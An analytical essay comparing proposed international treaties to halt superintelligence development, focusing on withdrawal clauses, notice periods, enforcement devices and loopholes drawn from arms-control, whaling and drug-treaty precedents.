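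The legal basis for this is doubtful. The article cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers would deny that this right covers bombing a data centre before any armed attack has taken place. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies, in effect, that states might attack each other's AI projects with or without a treaty, and that inspections and an orderly way to leave the treaty would make such attacks less likely.

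Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. They acknowledge that such barriers may fail, since UN sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. They also found no clear precedent for making a state surrender hardware before it leaves.

### Whether a departing state would comply

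A country with few AI chips would give up little by meeting these conditions. A leading AI power would be worse off withdrawing lawfully than staying, because it would lose the hardware that runs the existing models every member may keep using, and it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

The draft gives a government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence very little reason to withdraw lawfully. Such a government would need the hardware it had promised to give up. If it followed Article XV, it would have to warn its rivals a year ahead and surrender that hardware. If it broke the agreement instead, it would keep its chips, give no warning, and risk much the same protective actions.

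The Council's membership makes compliance even less likely. If the United States withdrew before anyone else had joined the Council, China would be the only remaining member. An American president would be very unlikely to ship the country's best AI chips abroad on terms that China had approved.

The requirement could be useful even if nobody obeyed it, because a refusal to surrender chips would show the other members what the departing state intended while they still had time to respond. A state that complied would pose little danger for years. Scher and colleagues think that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if existing chips and the chip supply chain were gone.

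They mention three devices that would depend less on the departing state's cooperation:

- killswitches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters;
- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences;
- data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the hardware if its owner withdrew.

All three would make it harder to withdraw from the agreement or openly breach it. But a killswitch could also be used in an unrelated crisis, such as a conflict over Taiwan, and either government might refuse to join on those terms. The draft leaves these devices out.

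### Finke's five-year term

Finke proposes an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the limit on computation. If the members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke considers several candidates, such as approval by a panel of experts or a long period without serious AI incidents, but does not recommend specific ones. He thinks measuring progress in safety would be the most accurate approach, but that nobody yet knows how to do it well. For example, he describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers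 opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke's model for postponing the decision is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The convention committed governments to research, and they added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. His AI agreement would instead impose its limit immediately and leave only the conditions for relaxing it to be decided later.

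Under Finke's plan, the ban would lapse after five years unless members agreed to continue it, so a single government could presumably end it by refusing, whereas in the whaling commission a minority could keep the moratorium in place indefinitely. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide instead. He also warns that companies expecting the ban to lapse would use the five years to prepare. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could get about 240 times as much out of the same computation by the end of the term.

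### Why four months

Members could also leave during the term if extraordinary events occurred. Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one company has already built a frontier facility in about four. With about four months' notice, a member that gave notice as soon as construction began could resume training by the time the outsider's facility opened, whereas 12 months' notice could keep it bound for another eight months.

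This reasoning assumes that members notice the construction immediately and that the limit is fairly high, roughly what a single American data centre contributes to training a leading model today. The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft is far lower. By their figures, 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach it, so 1,000 would take about 12 days. An outsider with that many chips would need to build little or nothing. Finke acknowledges that smaller facilities would take less time to build, and that good monitoring of outsiders could change the calculation.

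Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every capable state joined. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of five powers after the First World War, and to disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But a country that is far behind when the agreement begins could become capable within five years, and the agreement would then give members no way to leave in response.

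### What the earlier treaties provided

Finke surveyed eight cases, ranging from nuclear arms treaties to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most of their exit provisions deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

This is true only of criteria tied to a treaty's purpose. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 had a 15-year term, and the Washington treaty was to end for all five powers two years after any one of them gave notice. Some of Finke's dates are also wrong.

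| Treaty | Finke's account | What the treaty or record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the 1922 treaty ended in December 1936 |
| NPT | Six months' notice to withdraw | Three months' notice |
| New START (nuclear arms, 2010) | The parties renewed it a month before it expired | They extended it two days before it expired |
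| Paris Agreement | The United States first used the exit clause shortly after the agreement took effect | It announced its intention in 2017 but could not give notice until November 2019 |

The NPT correction slightly helps Finke's argument, because it makes four months look less short for a security treaty. The Washington correction is harder to reconcile with his argument. No power could end that treaty before 31 December 1936, and Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for ending it on that date. The treaty supports the idea of a fixed term with no early exit, but it also suggests that a dissatisfied power may wait and leave as soon as the term ends.

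### The 20-year plan

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published by ControlAI, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would first impose domestic controls, including licences for large training runs. A second phase would create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those controls. In June 2026, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, was still calling for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

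Critics often object that this kind of plan relies on national regulators who can resist political pressure. China's regulators have little independence from the Communist Party. Local officials there also have reasons to protect companies that bring growth and prestige, and some of them under-reported air pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors. American regulators can also yield to political pressure. Federal prosecutors left licensed cannabis businesses alone when the government told them to.

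A more serious difficulty is that incentives are unlikely to stay the same for 20 years. China depends on foreign technology for its best chips, and it would have less reason to respect a ban once it could make them itself. The plan's order is therefore risky, because it puts the first controls in place before creating the institutions meant to contain rivalry.

Scher and colleagues rely less on national regulators. Any training run between their two computation thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This would make it harder for a local government to shelter a favoured company, at least in facilities the inspectors knew about.

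### The earlier routes out of a ban

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same Article XV as Scher and colleagues' draft but very different voting rules. Its Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The table compares how the two texts treat the routes states have used to escape earlier bans. Finke's proposal is an outline rather than a treaty text, and apart from exit and expiry it leaves most of these routes open.

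| Route | Earlier example | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejoining with a reservation | Bolivia | Silent | Silent |
| Objecting to a new limit | Norway | Blocked, except that the United States and China each have a veto | Blocked |
| Using a research exemption as cover | Japan | Blocked without outside approval | Blocked without a two-thirds vote |
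| Open breach by a leading power | Canada, on cannabis | Blocked on paper, but the accused can probably veto a finding | Blocked, and a majority can find a violation |
| Non-enforcement inside a federation | United States, on cannabis | Blocked on paper | Blocked on paper |
| Outright exit | Japan | Permitted after surrendering chips | Permitted after surrendering chips |

Neither text mentions reservations or rejoining. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, a state could not reserve a right to build superintelligence, because that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A narrower reservation, such as one exempting a military site from some inspections, would be more arguable. When a treaty sets up an international organization, the organization must normally accept any reservation, so the Executive Council might get to decide. A state that copied Bolivia by leaving and rejoining with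 a reservation would also have to give up its chips before leaving, which makes this option much less attractive. Drafters could still prevent it by adding a sentence that bans reservations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model several other provisions, prohibits reservations to its articles.

Neither draft lets a state exempt itself from a new limit the way Norway did. In Scher and colleagues' version, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and the United States or China could veto that approval. A veto is a stronger power than Norway's because it would keep the old limit for everyone instead of exempting one country. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has no vetoes on such changes. With ten of its 15 Council members present, six votes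 would be enough to lower the limit even if the United States and China both objected. That would make the limit easier to tighten but the treaty much harder for those two governments to accept.

Both drafts allow exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and these exceptions can cover training above the main limit. Japan issued its own whaling permits, but under these drafts an international body would have to approve an exception and supervise the work. The remaining danger is that the United States and China could collude by approving each other's large training runs in the name of safety research, and under Scher and colleagues' rules no other member could stop them.

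An open breach by the United States or China would be the hardest case. Scher and colleagues require consensus for the Council's active decisions, so the accused government could probably block a finding that it had violated the agreement. The other could still take protective actions on its own. Under the draft, China could bomb an American data centre, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate if the attack was measured and met the article's conditions. A nuclear power could not be relied on to keep that promise. The drug treaty had almost no penalty to use against Canada, whereas this draft has a very severe one that might be too dangerous to use against the states most able to build superintelligence. Sanctions are an intermediate option.

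The American defence of state cannabis laws would fail under either draft. Both require each member to prohibit and prevent dangerous AI development throughout its territory, and neither contains the exception for constitutional limits that the Single Convention applies to penalties. The federal government could also enforce a limit on a few hundred large data centres far more easily than a ban on thousands of cannabis shops.

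Restrictions on research would be more vulnerable. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The annotations to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft point out that the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If a court struck down a ban on publishing AI research, the United States would be in breach of the treaty even though its government had not chosen to defy it.

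Outright exit is the only route that both drafts expressly permit. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could have an easier exit. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles without becoming a party, as it has done with the NPT. Article XV would then not apply to Taiwan, so a separate agreement would have to set out how it could end its commitment and what would happen to its factories.

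### Easy exit or hard exit

An easy exit may prevent violations as well as attract members. Finke argues that governments could change their minds about AI faster than about other subjects, and that a member with no plausible way to leave is more likely to break the rules. He assumes that no member can remotely disable another's chips, so the main penalty for a violation would be damage to the violator's reputation. Research on past treaty exits suggests that a government determined to build advanced AI would accept that damage.

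A strict exit clause would probably do little to deter most countries from joining. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to non-members, so a small country that refused to join would lose access to them anyway. If it joined, it could run existing models, and if it later left and had to hand the chips back, it would be no worse off than if it had never joined.

The United States and China are in a different position, because they already have the chips and no agreement can work without their participation. Each could veto new restrictions it disliked. But either government, if it came to think the limit was too strict, could not relax it without the other's consent or leave without giving up its hardware. It would have to comply unwillingly or cheat, so Article XV puts the most pressure to cheat on the two members whose cheating would matter most.

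Four months' notice would reduce that pressure, but each government would be less confident in the other. Because either could resume training within four months, both would want to keep their data centres and research teams ready. In an assurance game, that readiness could make the agreement less stable.

The case for easy exit also depends on how dangerous the countries outside the agreement are. MIRI argues that a coalition could stop other countries from developing superintelligence if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Members could then cut off a capable outsider's supplies instead of leaving the agreement themselves. This is a good answer while the supply chain remains concentrated, but a weaker one if chips keep spreading.

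The exit rule need not be the same at every stage. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path that begins with joint declarations, hotlines and confidential reports on powerful AI systems, and reaches a binding limit only later. A government could leave one of the early arrangements without putting anyone in much danger, so a short notice period would carry little risk and might bring in hesitant members. Leaving would be much more dangerous once the limit applied, so the United States and China would then have to accept a stricter exit rule, after several years in which each could observe the other's behavior.
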